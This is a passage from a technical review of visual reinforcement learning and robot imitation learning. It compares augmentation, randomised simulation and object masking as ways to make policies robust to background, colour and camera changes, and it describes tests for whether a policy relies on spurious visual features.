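**Augmentation** works best when it resembles the change the agent will face at test time. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random convolutions, which recolour the image, help most with new colours, and that blending in unrelated photographs helps most with video backgrounds. In the hardest video setting in common use, described in *StarWM* (2026), the video covers the whole background, including the ground. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) lists these scores for a walking task in that setting: 110 for DrQ, which only shifts the image; 348 for SVEA, which uses stronger augmentation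 and stabilises the value targets; and 814 for SMG, which learns to separate foreground from background.

Park, Myung and colleagues (*VIGOR*, 2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of visual change. Their method strongly augments half of each batch and trains the world model to predict the codes of mildly augmented images. Its average score on six control tasks was 778, compared with 726 for SVEA and 599 for TD-MPC2, the agent it builds on. On the two tasks where they tried it, strongly augmenting every sample gave only 48% of VIGOR's score. They attribute this to errors in the code that accumulate as the world model predicts further ahead. In *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* (2024), naively adding augmentation to an earlier world model reduced its success rate on a button-pressing task from 78% to 1%.

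The benefit on robots varies a lot. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) estimates an average gain of 10 percentage points, with 48 on one task and none on another. Xing and colleagues used a generative model to show each of their two robot tasks from the other's viewpoint. This raised the success rate with swapped viewpoints to 55%, but new demonstrations raised it more.

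**Randomised simulation** is the idea behind training on the Distracting Control Suite, which plays videos behind simulated bodies, recolours the bodies and moves the camera. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, report these averages over six tasks with new videos:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| VIBES, their method | 701 |
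| HRSSM | 599 |
| CoRe | 586 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |

Variation across training environments is evidently not enough by itself, since the training loss also makes a large difference. VIBES requires its code to predict rewards and the next code, and limits how much information the code can hold. The benchmark's background videos are distractors because they play independently of the state. The benchmark therefore doesn't test backgrounds that predict reward, which a loss based on predicting reward does not push the code to discard.

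Letting the agent intervene would address spurious features directly. It could switch off or cover a dashboard light, for example, which would create a second environment. The agents in these benchmarks can't change the background, so the benchmark scores don't show whether this would work. In imitation learning, the closest evidence is still de Haan and colleagues' use of trial runs.

Expert demonstrations help when they contain exceptions to the correlation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that must pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, the robot usually pulled horizontally when the background was white. The policy trained on them succeeded in 44% of trials against a white background. The researchers then identified the demonstrations that contributed most to the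 failures and rebalanced the data. This raised success to 84% without new queries, because the demonstrations already included exceptions.

**Object masks** remove the background, so training doesn't need to vary it. In *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025), a person lists words such as "robot" and "cube", pretrained models find the matching regions, and the policy receives one code per region. Under severe changes in camera, lighting, colour and texture on eight manipulation tasks, two augmentation and masking methods lost 59% of their reward and DrQ-v2 lost over 90%. SegDAC earned 88% more reward than the best alternative, but it still lost 68% on one cube-lifting task when the table changed to a confusing colour. A mask also can't separate an object's shape from its colour, so it doesn't help if the spurious feature belongs to the object itself. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware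 Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) augments the relevant region too, but people still choose both the region and the augmentation.

### The wrong feature varied, or the right one erased

A policy's robustness to one kind of change is a poor predictor of its robustness to another. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot policies under seven kinds of change, with 10,030 variants by the count in *DIVA* (2026). OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93% of trials with new backgrounds but in 56% with new camera positions. The success rate of a model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell by about one percentage point with new backgrounds and by 79 points, to 9.8%, with new camera positions. The more recent *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 94% with new backgrounds and 61% with new camera positions. Its overall figure of 88% needs checking,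 because its other published rates allow at most 83% with the mix of variants that *DIVA* lists. VIGOR also still struggles with camera rotation.

Augmentation can also remove information that a task needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) compared two robot policies on ordinary and greyscale images. On greyscale images, the success rate of the policy trained without augmentation fell from 81.2% to zero, while that of the policy trained with augmentation went from 79.4% to 80.1%, because it had learned to ignore colour. In the standard tasks, robots rarely have to choose between objects that differ only in colour, so a policy that ignores colour can still score well. A car trained the same way might stop distinguishing red lights from green. Training for invariance across environments would preserve this distinction, because the colour of a traffic light has the same consequences in every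 environment.

### Testing whether a policy relies on a feature

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the condition for a policy that doesn't rely on a shortcut. If u is the feature that should determine the action a and v is the suspect one, then

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u).

The direct test holds the state fixed, changes only v, and compares the policy's actions. In the coloured lock, this means showing the policy the same circle on blue and then on red. A policy that depends on the symbol chooses action 1 both times, while one that depends on the colour switches to action 2.

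A policy may also change its behaviour because the image is unfamiliar, so the test needs a control, such as a circle on green. If red produces action 2 and green has no effect, the policy is using the colour. If both make it act erratically, it may be failing on new images. The greyscale result above is ambiguous because a policy that had never seen greyscale images could fail on them without using colour to choose its actions.

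The test also needs enough comparisons. If the action stays the same in all of 300 independent pairs, we can be 95% confident that it changes in fewer than 1% of pairs. Over the lock's ten decisions, a 1% rate could still make almost one episode in ten fail.

Changing the images in a simulator also shows what the reliance costs. For a policy π that acts on the current image alone, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, define the behaviour it produces in each latent state of environment e as

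π_e(a | s) = Σ π(a | x) q_e(x | s),

where the sum runs over images x. If only the images differ between two environments, any difference in reward comes entirely from the difference between these two state policies. Their benchmark therefore varies one visual factor at a time in a platform game. New backgrounds and changes in lighting or colour often destroyed a standard PPO agent's success, while changes to the character's appearance did much less harm. In several cases the agent kept moving forward but no longer completed the task, so total reward can hide a failure that the success rate reveals.

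Freed and colleagues tested whether agents' learned codes retain the room in which a cube-lifting task takes place. They took images from 88 different rooms and, for each one, found the five images with the nearest codes, leaving out those from the same episode. With VIBES, 8.0% of these neighbours showed the same room, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3 and about 1.1% by chance. The two agents' rewards did not differ significantly, so DreamerV3's policy may make little use of the room information its code retains.

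A designer can check a test for reliance on spurious features by adding a known shortcut to the training environment. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides environments with an added feature that encodes the best action during training and becomes noise afterwards. If an agent's performance collapses when the feature becomes noise, but the test found no reliance on it, the test isn't sensitive enough to rule out unknown shortcuts in other policies.
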